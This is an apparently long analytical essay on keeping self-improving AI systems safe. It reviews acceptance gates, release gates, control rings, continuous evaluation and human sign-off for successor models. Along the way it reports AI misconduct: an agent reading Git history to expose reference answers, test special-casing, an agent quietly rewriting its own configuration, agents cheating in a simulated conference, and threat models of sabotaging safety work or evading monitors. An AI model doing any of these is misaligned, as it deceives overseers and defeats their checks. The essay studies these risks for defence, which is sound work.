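Hu and Tang tested this view most directly. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions in loops and measured the results on 600 held-out items. They confirmed that most proposals are bad. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one. Yet none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested beat the greedy rule over whole runs. ZayxShawn had observed a decline in loops without real improvements, which Hu and Tang saw in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered ones.

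Hu and Tang base their explanation on the same reuse of test items that causes the problem. An incumbent that won partly by luck has an inflated score on those items. If its true ability would earn 27 correct answers out of 40 but it got 30, the next candidate has to beat 30. The inflated score acts as a hidden threshold, an effect they call lock-in. With 16 reused items, the measured gains of edits accepted against an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, while a model that assumes fresh items predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang say they have not isolated the cause. Lock-in could also block real improvements, and drawing new test items in every round didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

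Other evidence also suggests that reuse does less damage than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks have often remained informative. In its experiments, one agent searches with access to a test set, then describes its strategy in a short prompt to a fresh agent that has only the training data. This transfer should preserve strategies that work in general but not those that exploit quirks of the test set. The method flagged every case in which an agent had exploited the test set and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

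A stricter acceptance test therefore probably mainly prevents pointless changes, and only sometimes improves the system. Preventing them is still useful before a release, because a loop that accepts 13 useless edits produces 13 new versions, each slightly different from the one people last evaluated. But there is little evidence that adopting PACE leads to a higher final score.

### Protecting what already works

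A candidate can pass PACE and still break tasks that the incumbent handled well, provided that it fixes more than it breaks. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore measure the two effects separately. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold, and their theory leaves the language model unchanged.)

Let $Z$ be the share of users' tasks that the incumbent fails, with every task scored from 0 to 1. The first quantity, $L$, is the average improvement on the failed tasks multiplied by $Z$. The second, $D$, is the average size of the change in score, up or down, on the tasks at which the incumbent succeeds. If $J$ is an agent's expected score over all users' tasks, then

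$$J(\text{candidate}) - J(\text{incumbent}) \geq L - (1 - Z)\,D$$

Suppose an incumbent fails 40% of its tasks and a candidate raises the average score on those tasks by 0.3, so that $L = 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$. If scores on the other tasks change by an average of 0.05 in either direction, they lower the overall score by at most $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$, so the candidate is better by at least 0.09. If they change by an average of 0.2, the possible loss is 0.12, and the candidate is no longer guaranteed to be better.

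In practice, a tester has only estimates, which the rule marks with hats. It accepts a candidate if

$$\hat{L} \geq \tau, \qquad \hat{D} \leq \delta, \qquad \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat{Z} + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest acceptable gain, $\delta$ is the largest acceptable change on tasks that already work, and each $\varepsilon$ is a margin of error. The last condition requires the candidate to come out ahead even if every estimate is off by its full margin. If the margins hold, the guaranteed gains from successive changes add up, and the developer can fix one error probability for the entire run.

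The theorem assumes that the tasks used to develop an edit are separate from those used to judge it, and that users bring the same mix of tasks whichever version they have. The second assumption is doubtful for a real product, since people give a better coding agent harder work. Cai and colleagues offer a correction, but it requires a bound on the shift in tasks before deployment. The developer also needs new data after every adoption, because the old records show which tasks the previous incumbent failed and the developer has already used them to choose its successor.

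Meeting the margins of error can take a lot of testing. Under the paper's basic bound, estimating one agent's expected score on a single task to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 attempts. The rule also limits how far agents can improve. Because $D$ counts improvements as well as losses, the rule treats every change on a successful task as possible damage. With a failure rate of 10% and an allowed change of 0.1, it can accept no more changes once the incumbent's expected score reaches 0.91, even with perfect measurements. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that counts only measured losses and can still accept changes past this point.

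A related validation rule was tested on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three ways of generating edits produced 96 outputs each, and the rule accepted only two of the 288. In later tests on separate problems, about a third of the outputs appeared to meet the target, including both that the rule had accepted. One rejected edit turned out to raise the expected score by at least 5.6 points. Its estimated gain on failed tasks had been well above the required 0.05, but with 48 validation problems the lower end of the margin of error was 0.038.

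The target was also loose because it required only $L \geq 0.05$ while allowing $D$ to reach 0.50. By the inequality above, these limits guarantee an overall gain only for an agent that fails more than nine tasks in ten. The trial is better evidence of how many useful edits a cautious rule rejects than of how well the full rule protects users.

An average can also hide a severe loss on a small group of tasks. Suppose that 5% of the tasks an agent handles correctly are requests for passwords, which it refuses. A candidate that grants all of these requests, but is otherwise unchanged on the tasks the agent handled correctly, has $D = 0.05$ and could pass the rule if it fixed enough bugs. Cai and colleagues show how to limit the change within every group above a chosen size, but smaller groups require more test data. For a release decision, a separate test of the few behaviours that must never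 get worse would be more direct.

### Checking edits for leaked answers

None of the statistical gates checks what an edit contains. A proposer that has seen the right answers can write them into the agent's prompt. HarnessEvolve, a system from Huawei, runs this risk by design. It gives the agent the correct answer to a task it failed, has it produce a proper solution, and compares that solution with the failed attempt to find where the attempt went wrong.

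*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) puts a content check before the performance test. A separate language model reads each edited file and rates, from 0 to 1, the extent to which it contains the failed questions and their answers. The check rejects the edit if any file scores above 0.8 or gains more than five worked examples. The proposer then gets the reason and can revise the edit up to three times.

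In an experiment with questions about telecommunications networks, the full system raised an agent's accuracy from 43.4% to 86.9%. Without the content check, accuracy reached 80.1%. This fits the idea that the check helps the search find lessons that carry over to new questions. But the researchers removed the limits on leaked answers and on worked examples together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

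The judge may also miss an answer that has been paraphrased. Asking it several times would not show whether it had, because, as Lu notes, repeated agreement among judges whose errors are related doesn't justify trusting them. Planting known leaks and counting how many the judge misses would be more informative.

HarnessEvolve's performance test is much weaker than PACE. It compares the candidate with the incumbent on a current batch of 40 tasks and on up to two earlier batches. Jiang and colleagues set the required gain to zero, so a tie on the current batch is enough, and the candidate may do worse by one task in 40 on each earlier batch. At the end of each pass through the training tasks, the system picks the accepted version that scores best on separate validation tasks. A loop could easily combine the content check with a stricter statistical gate, since the content check examines the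 edit and the gate examines its results.

### Release gates written before the feature

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) extends strict testing from single edits to every feature a system gains. Before anyone builds a new feature, its developer writes automatic tests that the feature must pass, so a self-improving system can't choose a target it has already met. Each test checks a claim that a measurement could disprove, such as that no instruction hidden in a document will cause a real action. The whole suite, including the tests for all earlier features, runs again on every change.

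Soni built Antahkarana, an open-source system for running agents, in this way. Every action an agent proposes must pass through a "control ring", which rates the action's risk. If the ring allows the action, it issues a single-use token valid only for that action. The components that send messages or change files do not act without a valid token.

The system can propose changes only to rules in its own policy, such as a risk threshold or a list of blocked actions. The proposal format cannot express a change to the tests. Software compares the old and new rules to determine whether the change is stricter or looser, whatever the proposer claims. A stricter rule can take effect automatically once it passes the tests, while a looser one always needs a person's approval. The proposer must also predict how its change will affect recorded cases, and the system drops the proposal if the prediction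 is wrong. In one demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying a person from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. For a change like this, the acceptance gate and the release gate are the same, because the new rule takes effect as soon as it passes the tests.

This arrangement works because thresholds and lists have an obvious order, which most edits to an agent's code lack. For example, when the Darwin Gödel Machine gave itself a better tool for editing files, the change was neither stricter nor looser. Soni later let the loop improve the system's abilities as well, but under different conditions. The gate accepts only a strict gain in verified correctness, and the loop can't edit the gate. In a test on real hardware, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

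To check the control ring, Soni wrote a simplified model of it and had a program go through all 291 states that the model can reach within small limits. In these states, no action happened without a valid token, no agent acted after a supervisor had stopped it, and no token worked twice.

A faulty checker that approves everything would have reported the same result, so Soni also ran the checker on deliberately broken models. It found the shortest route to an unauthorized action (four steps), to an action after a stop (eight), and to a reused token (five). The broken models are part of the permanent test suite, so a test would fail if a later bug stopped the checker from catching such errors. The practice takes little effort, and developers could use it for other kinds of gate.

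The evidence for the system as a whole is weaker. Soni alone designed the method, built the software, wrote the tests and reported the results, and openly calls the results self-graded. The 291 states are also those of a small model, not the running code. To check that the two match, Soni replays records of the system's behaviour through the model, which accepted a million synthetic legal records and rejected a hand-made illegal one. This makes a mismatch less likely, but it would miss a bug that appears in none of the records.

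The model also leaves out the component that rates risk. If that component rates a dangerous action as low risk, the control ring issues a valid token and the action goes ahead, even though all three properties still hold.

### What the gates leave unmeasured

The last example illustrates an objection to every gate of this kind, which is that passing it shows only that a change does well on what the gate measures. *EvoTrainer* (2026) reports an actual failure. A coding agent in training could run commands that displayed a project's Git history, the record of past changes, which exposed the reference solutions. The agent's validation score reached 48.80 with this leak and was 31.04 after the researchers removed it.

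A stricter statistical test would not have helped, because the agent did solve more test items. HarnessEvolve's content check looks for answers in edited files, but here the answers were in the environment. An audit of the agent's behaviour found the problem from unusual Git commands and a sudden increase in response length.

Held-out tests don't always catch such problems either. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) finds that a strong proposer can pass benchmark-specific knowledge to a weaker agent through the agent's scaffold. The agent then does better on the held-out items too, because they come from the same benchmark, even though its reasoning hasn't improved.

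The designers of these tests mostly agree with the objection. ZayxShawn presents PACE as protection against noise and writes that it "cannot certify improvements the dev set cannot see". Lu would have developers reduce the measured gain by a separately justified allowance for the difference between test conditions and real use.

Cai and colleagues quantify a related gap, between the score of an agent's output and its true value. If the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$ for any output the agent might produce, a measured gain of $\gamma$ is a true gain of at least $\gamma - 2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a measured gain of 0.09 is a true gain of at least 0.05. Objective hacking breaks this limit, because an agent that special-cases a test to make it pass gets full marks for work that is worth nothing to the user.

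Soni proposes leaving the evaluation to other people. The system would run in production for months against limits on false alarms and response times that Soni sets beforehand, and Soni would invite outsiders to attack it. Neither trial was complete when Soni published the method.

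## The view that evaluation must last as long as the system evolves

A system can pass a strict acceptance gate every night for a month and end up very different from the version that people evaluated. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that a single evaluation before release can't be enough for an AI system that keeps producing new things. They want safety research to come before wide use, and testing to continue for as long as the systems evolve. They are more concerned with how long a good safety result remains valid than with whether a change is an improvement, which is the question gate designers ask.

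### What makes a system open-ended

The argument depends on a definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024). A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. These might be aircraft designs, proofs or successive versions of a coding agent.

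Let $A_t$ be the product at time $t$, $M_t$ the observer's predictive model after seeing everything up to then, and $\mathrm{err}(t, t')$ the average error that $M_t$ makes in predicting the later product $A_{t'}$. The system is novel if

$$\forall\, t < t'\ \ \exists\, t^* > t':\quad \mathrm{err}(t, t^*) > \mathrm{err}(t, t')$$

An observer who stops learning at time $t$ can pick any later product, and a still less predictable one will eventually follow it. The system is learnable if

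$$\forall\, t < t' < t^*:\quad \mathrm{err}(t', t^*) < \mathrm{err}(t, t^*)$$

so an observer who has watched for longer makes better predictions.

A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because a viewer soon learns the statistics of the static and nothing new follows. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated random channels, the viewer always sees something new, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

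Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and on the time available. Hughes and colleagues give the example of aircraft designs that teach an engineering student something but may mean nothing to a mouse and be already familiar to a more advanced alien. They also discuss AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty levels off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended with a horizon of one month. No finite run could confirm that a system meets the full definition, which covers all future times. Sheth and colleagues therefore apply their argument to a continuum of systems, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an application of open-ended methods to coding.

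The definition excludes a case that overseers have particular reason to fear. If a system's products become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers. Hughes and colleagues point out that people could not give such a system informed oversight.

### How a safety result expires

Sheth and colleagues write $h(A_{t'})$ for the harm that a future product does, and define its risk as the harm that the observer expects at time $t$:

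$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$$

A product is acceptably safe if this risk is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. A safety certificate fails over time if

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

The imagined company's coding agent might be within the limit on Tuesday and above it three weeks later. A certificate based on Tuesday's version would not cover the later one.

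The formula doesn't quite capture this worry. Both risks have the subscript $t$, so both are estimates that the observer makes at the start. An observer who can already tell that the later agent will be too risky could simply put an expiry date on the certificate. The more dangerous case is one in which the early estimate for the later agent is low and wrong:

$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{but} \quad R_{t^*}(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

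The formula also does not depend on open-endedness, because a company that sells a safe product this year and already expects next year's model to be unsafe would satisfy it.

Novelty gives some reason to expect wrong estimates, because later products are harder to predict. But a surprising product need not be harmful. AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go by playing against itself, is one of the main examples of an open-ended system in Hughes and colleagues' paper, and its strategies hurt nobody. Inferring harm from novelty also requires assuming that the search can reach harmful products and that nothing in the loop keeps them out. Sheth and colleagues partly concede this when they apply the same formula to alignment with human values and note that it doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. These assumptions are easy to accept for a coding agent with access to customers'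 passwords, but hard to accept for the formula that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres.

Still, the two conditions together make a good case for repeated evaluation. Learnability means that a tester who examined the system last week can predict tomorrow's version better than one who stopped a year ago, and novelty means that no tester can stop for good. But repeated evaluation improves only the predictions that the tester's error measure covers. A tester who tracks bug fixes will get better at predicting bug fixes and may learn nothing about password leaks.

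The company can also avoid most of the problem by freezing the product. If it releases a fixed copy of Monday's agent, Monday's evaluation still applies to the software customers have, whatever the search loop produces afterwards. Customers may use the agent differently over time, but that is true of any software. One evaluation is not enough when the search continues after release and each new incumbent goes straight to users.

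Freezing has to include everything that persists between tasks. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an instance of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's configuration file. The resulting change in behaviour went unnoticed for two weeks. Freezing only the language model would not have prevented this. Another of their examples supports their case less well. An OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails after its working memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. A frozen agent can fail in the same way, and an ordinary pre-release test with long enough tasks might have caught the problem.

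### Which proposals are ready to use

Sheth and colleagues propose continuous evaluation, benchmarks that change with the system, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) of the whole process, limits on novelty or complexity per step, and mandatory audits. They offer these as research directions, without test schedules or numerical thresholds. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of the missing detail for the first three.

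For continuous evaluation, they measure how each accepted update changes the rate of one particular harm:

$$\Delta r = r(S_{t+1};\, J^*, E^*) - r(S_t;\, J^*, E^*)$$

Here $S_t$ is the system at time $t$, $J^*$ is a fixed judge, and $E^*$ is a fixed test environment. If an agent leaks a password in 1% of tests before an update and 3% after it, $\Delta r$ is two percentage points. To find out whether continued updating causes such a rise, testers can start two identical copies on the same tasks, let one evolve, freeze the other, and compare them later.

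A further measure compares accepted edits with all proposed edits to show whether the acceptance gate favours dangerous ones. Suppose the proposer offers two edits equally often, one with a harmful-action rate of 10% and one with 30%. The average rate across proposals is 20%, so if the gate always accepts the second edit, accepted edits have a rate ten percentage points above average. The calculation is simple, but the company has to keep and test the edits it rejects.

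Results from benchmarks that change with the system are harder to interpret. If an agent leaks passwords in 1% of January's tests and 4% of a new set in June, the increase could come from a change in the agent or in the tests. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping the old tests and rescoring saved versions of the system. If the January agent also leaks in 4% of the June tests, the new tests are probably just better at finding leaks. A company could use changing benchmarks today if it took this precaution.

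The same researchers describe an experiment that would red-team the whole process. Testers save a copy of the system, then give the search loop a bad example, such as a repair that works by bypassing a permission check. They let the system evolve, remove the example and check whether the behaviour remains. If it does, they repair the system and restart the search to see whether the problem returns. Deleting the original example won't help if an agent has stored the bypass as a reusable skill.

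Evaluators still need such attacks even if they watch what the search produces. Hughes and colleagues note that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage of all the possibilities. Researchers have found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

Limits on each step are much less developed. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search within a small distance of behaviours known to be safe, or limiting how much complexity may change between products. Both ideas require a way to measure distance. For coding agents, the size of an edit is a poor measure, because a one-line edit can remove a permission check and a thousand-line edit may change only comments. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate novelty and risk instead, but the limit would then be only as reliable as the model's judgement.

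*Qualixar OS* (2026), which describes software for coordinating agents, lets its reward signal rise by at most 0.15 per iteration. After five iterations or three times the budget, the loop stops and a person takes over. The iteration limit is clear and easy to enforce, but the reward cap is less useful for safety because an edit that makes an agent leak passwords might not raise its reward.

Mandatory audits are the vaguest proposal. Sheth and colleagues want policymakers to require them for "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems, but they don't define that phrase or say how often audits should happen.

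### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues write that open-ended AI faces an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is the rate at which a system produces new things, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system respects constraints and avoids harm. Sheth and colleagues call the trade-off structural, but they give no proof and do not measure the three quantities.

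Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These figures suggest that the project grew faster than its security. They can't establish a trade-off, since there is no slower or less inventive project to compare it with.

A narrower claim is easier to defend. Suppose a search loop produces $s$ versions a week, a proper evaluation of each takes $e$ hours, and the testers have $H$ hours. They can keep up only if

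$$s \cdot e \leq H$$

A company with 40 hours of testing time a week and an eight-hour evaluation can test five versions a week. If it wants seven, or if the versions become so unusual that each needs 12 hours, it can't test everything. But it could hire more testers or find a more efficient test, such as PACE, which was more efficient in its main experiment. The trade-off is plausible for a team that already uses its testing time well, but "necessarily" is too strong.

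Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue for a different trilemma and state their assumptions. They claim that a society of AI agents can't evolve continuously, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged. In their model, the agents repeatedly retrain on their own outputs. Let $\pi^*$ describe the outputs that human safety standards call for, and $\Theta_t$ the state of all the agents in round $t$. If nothing enters from outside, then

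$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \leq I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The agents can't gain information about human standards, but the inequality lets them keep what they have, so the decline needs a further argument. It comes from sampling. A type of refusal that makes up one output in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. The researchers assume that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are absent, the behaviour becomes less likely in the next round.

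This argument is better than the triangle because readers can check its premises, although it supports "tends to erode" rather than "impossible". It is also about retraining, whereas many search loops edit only the scaffold. The point about isolation applies more widely. If every test in a loop is about fixing bugs, the loop gets no outside information about password leaks, even if people wrote all the tests.

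### Tests proposed in 2020

Some of these concerns go back to *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). The paper distinguishes what the designers want (the ideal objective), what the search rewards (the explicit incentives) and what a resulting agent in effect pursues (the agent incentives). Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction and so produced hunger, which served our ancestors well but now contributes to obesity.

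The imagined company wants an agent that fixes customers' bugs without causing harm, but its search rewards a higher score on 300 bugs. The winning agent may in effect aim to pass tests by whatever means work. A higher score is evidence only about what the search rewards, so an evaluation also needs situations where the company's goal, the search's reward and the agent's aim would lead to different behavior, such as a task in which the quickest way to pass a test is to delete it.

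The distinction also shows a weakness in Sheth and colleagues' description of open-ended AI as having no fixed objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed objective, its benchmark score, but its designers could not specify in advance what kind of agent would score well.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed several experiments on how far people can predict and control such searches. In one, researchers run a search for a while, copy its state and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies end up similar, the outcome was largely settled by the time of the split. If they diverge, a single run is weak evidence of what the search might produce next time.

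Researchers have since run experiments of this kind in digital evolution, to explain how searches succeed rather than to test their safety. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, give a step-by-step guide and an example in which programs evolve to solve a problem. They restart the search many times from different points in its history and count how often it succeeds. A jump in the success rate between two points shows that something that happened between them made success more likely. In their example, the chance of eventual success sometimes rose without a matching rise in the population's scores.

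The company could use the same method to look for danger. It would restart its search 20 times from turn 40, count how many runs produce an agent that leaks passwords, and repeat this from turn 20. If the scores don't show when success becomes likely, they may not show when a leak becomes likely either. The main obstacle is cost. If 80 turns cost $22,000, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 20 restarts from the halfway point would cost about $220,000. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend starting with a few widely spaced points and adding more only where the results change sharply.

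Another of the 2020 proposals is a search that must never evaluate a forbidden candidate. In the simplest version, the search must find as many new ways for a robot to move as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. In a harder version, it is given lists of wanted and unwanted types of product, and must find good examples of the wanted types without ever discovering good examples of the unwanted ones. Published runs of either benchmark are hard to find. The task is difficult because the search has to recognize a bad candidate before testing it, and novel candidates are harder to predict. Avoiding forbidden candidates matters most when the test itself could do damage, for example if a candidate has real network access.

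Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested training agents in a coarse simulator and then moving them to a more accurate one that represents the real world. For POET, which evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them, researchers could change some physical constants or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics engine. Google ran a similar test when it compared AlphaEvolve's simulator results with measurements from its data centres. A company with a coding agent could run its search in small mock projects and then test the result in a full copy of a customer's system with fake passwords. A large difference in behaviour between the two would suggest that the mock projects are a poor guide to real use.

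### Objections and replies

Sheth and colleagues argue that cooperation between agents in a controlled setting may not last in a long, loosely constrained run, and that group dynamics can also make failures worse. They are responding to the view that groups of agents may develop cooperative behaviour without imposed rules. Their reply seems right, since agents can also cooperate to leak a password they should protect.

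Others stress that open-ended methods make AI more robust, for instance by generating varied attacks for testing. Sheth and colleagues agree and recommend such uses, but argue that the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict. The two positions are compatible, because a search that generates attacks for sandbox testing poses a different risk from one that updates a product customers are using.

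The most serious objection is that open-ended systems may be impossible to constrain without destroying what makes them useful, and that too much caution would delay valuable science. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly and that early analysis can prevent both harm and hasty regulation later. This addresses the worry about delay but not the possibility that no constraint works, in which case analysis would be of little use. Their reply also fits poorly with their own statement that the risks must be addressed "before further development", a much stronger demand than safety before large-scale deployment.

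Freezing the released version is a better answer to the objection that evaluation is futile. Even if nobody can steer an open-ended search, a company can keep its users on a tested version while the search continues in a sandbox. If the company wants to send users untested updates, it can't finish the evaluation before release, since on this view evaluation never ends. It can still save every version, set up the fixed tests, and give someone the authority to stop the updates before release.

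## The view that humans must approve each new generation

Some proposals would require a person's approval when an AI system produces its successor or promotes it to do the next round of work. This differs from giving someone at a company the authority to stop an update, since updates may still go through by default. In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing called for a red line of this kind, which would bar AI systems from improving themselves or one another unless people explicitly approved and took part.

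At the imagined company, a human would have to approve a candidate before it became the incumbent, because the incumbent proposes the following nights' edits. The search could still generate and test 200 candidates a night without approval. Most proposals for such approval are about frontier developers, whose models now help build their successors, but the same requirement would suit a search loop.

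### Minimum safeguards for automated AI research

The Beijing red line did not specify what would count as meaningful approval. In 2025, 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and government policy spent two days working on the problem. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains their four recommendations.

Two of these should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a developer's research and engineering. A developer has reached this point if giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would.

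By then, the developer's staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its systems and why it believes they are safe. The worry is that an agent with unintended goals might sabotage this work by planting harmful examples in training data, falsifying a safety experiment, or failing to report another model's bad behaviour. Clymer and colleagues also say that staff shouldn't let AI systems judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them.

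The developer should also be able to detect serious misuse of computing power by its own agents. An agent allotted computing power for experiments could use it for an unauthorized training run or for research into evading its monitors. Suggested measures include a cap on the computing power for each experiment and a plan for shutting down agents that behave suspiciously.

The other two recommendations have a later deadline, the point at which AI agents could rapidly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities. Capabilities are catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Rapidly" means within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a few people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues think this point may never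 come.

Before it does, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk, including risks from systems that only their own staff use. When the paper appeared, government institutes tested models only before external release, so rapid progress inside a company could have caught them unprepared. Developers should also have security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing their critical software and to stop AI systems from copying it out. Stealing a self-improving system is worse than ordinary theft because the stolen copy may keep getting more capable.

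These recommendations prepare a company for human approval but don't require it. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they name nobody who must approve a successor. The recommendation about understanding matters most for the red line, since a person who doesn't know how a successor was made can only approve it on trust. Clymer and colleagues also estimate that most of the safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a developer that starts when it reaches the threshold will be late.

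### Sign-off for successors and an outside panel

In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) describe a much more detailed structure, developed for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. An AI model that does research would work in a sandbox and act on the world only through a gateway. The gateway, which is ordinary software rather than another AI model, carries out only operations that people have approved in advance and records each one. The model can't propose one action and run another. Soni's control ring, with its single-use tokens, works on a similar principle.

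Before a project starts, human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. Routine work proceeds without delay, while actions that are harder to reverse need a written case and human sign-off. These include changes to the next model's training process and to its evaluations. Evaluations are included because a system that can edit its own tests can pass any check that depends on them. At the imagined company, running the 300 test bugs would be routine, but removing 20 of them would need a written case, even if the agent had correctly identified them as duplicates.

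Creating or promoting a successor would always require human approval. Automated monitors would check the model's actions and could freeze a run without human approval, but only a person on an independent external panel could lift the freeze. The panel would report to a new government body and could bypass the company's board.

Letting monitors freeze a run but requiring a panel to clear the freeze makes runs easy to stop and hard to restart, which is sensible if a bad successor could do lasting damage. But false alarms could overwhelm the panel. If a model takes 10,000 actions a day and the monitors wrongly freeze one in 1,000, the panel has ten freezes a day to investigate. It would either hold up the research or start clearing freezes without much thought.

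Ginns and colleagues worked through five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems had shown in real experiments, and concluded that the structure would stop three of them before they took effect. This was a paper exercise, in which no research model tried to get around a working gateway and no panel had to decide under commercial pressure. The designers also judged their own design. Such an exercise is a good way to find flaws in a plan, but its result is almost no evidence of how often the structure would work in practice.

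### Which changes need approval

A rule that required human approval for every improvement would stop ordinary software work. Through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to work out where closer oversight should begin. The institute sees broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a security risk but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

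In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson takes up the institute's task of separating routine AI development from true self-improvement, and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. An approval rule works better if it applies to configurations rather than to models alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without any change to its language model, so a rule that applied only to models would not have required any new approval.

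Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) gives a sharper definition with three conditions: the system makes lasting changes to whatever produces its intelligence, its ability to make such changes compounds, and people have little control over the loop. The imagined company's agent clearly meets the first and third, since its edits last and nobody reviews them. The second is much harder to establish, and even the *Hyperagents* experiments did not settle it for their own system. The company might need months of data to find out whether the definition applied, and by then it would have promoted dozens of successors.

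A trigger should therefore depend on facts that someone can check before the promotion. The Stanford piece also suggests that managers ask whether the system can alter its own code or training without human review of each material change, a more practical question that the company could answer in an afternoon.

In July 2026, a Chinese proposal sorted systems by how much of the improvement loop they carry out. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI begins to build itself"), a repost of an article from the Economic Observer, sets out five levels:

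| Level | What the AI system does | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimizes automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and stored logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and modifies structures | Limited resources and compulsory external tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audits |
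| 5 | Completes the whole loop of self-improvement | No unsupervised development; top-level security and joint international evaluation for every experiment |

The scheme adds four gates. A capability gate limits a system's permission to modify itself or do original research, and a resource gate controls its access to key resources. An evaluation gate divides the steps of the loop so that no single system can complete it. A deployment gate requires human approval for every major change. The article criticizes OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for starting from a model's capabilities and catastrophic risks without breaking up the loop.

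Breaking up the loop is a useful idea because it doesn't require anyone to predict how capable the next version will be. The boundaries between the levels are less clear. AlphaEvolve fits level 2. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed goal, but it rewrote its own structure, which suggests level 3. The classification matters because external testing is compulsory only at level 3.

The proposals differ most in who can overrule the company:

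| Proposal | What triggers the gate | Who decides | Evidence required | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Two stages of automation, as deadlines for safeguards | The developer, which informs its government of catastrophic risks | Staff's own understanding of training, tests and safeguards | Nobody named |
| Ginns and colleagues | A successor, or an action that is hard to reverse | Human reviewers | A written case for changes to training or evaluations, and the gateway's record | The outside panel alone can lift a freeze |
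| Institute for Security and Technology | Self-improvement beyond routine development | To be worked out with developers, evaluators and governments | Risk thresholds that the initiative aims to identify | Escalation procedures that it aims to develop |
| Huxiu | The system's level, and any major change | Human approvers, plus a licence at level 4 | Logs from level 2, external tests from level 3 | Human approvers, if the reversal is itself a major change |

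An outside panel is an advantage when the company has already announced a successor or sold access to it, because the company's own managers then have strong reasons not to reverse their decision.

### Will people just sign?

A person who approves successors every day may soon stop reading the evidence. Suppose the imagined company promotes a new incumbent every night and one in 200 is dangerous. The reviewer would go more than six months, on average, between dangerous ones, and few people would stay attentive for that long.

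Risk tiers help by reducing the number of decisions. The company could also test its reviewers, as Soni tested a checking program, by occasionally giving them deliberately faulty successors and counting how many they approve. If they miss half of the planted faults, their approval should carry little weight in a decision to release the agent to customers.

Speed is another problem. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers put 100 AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organizers a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and people read the complaints only afterwards.

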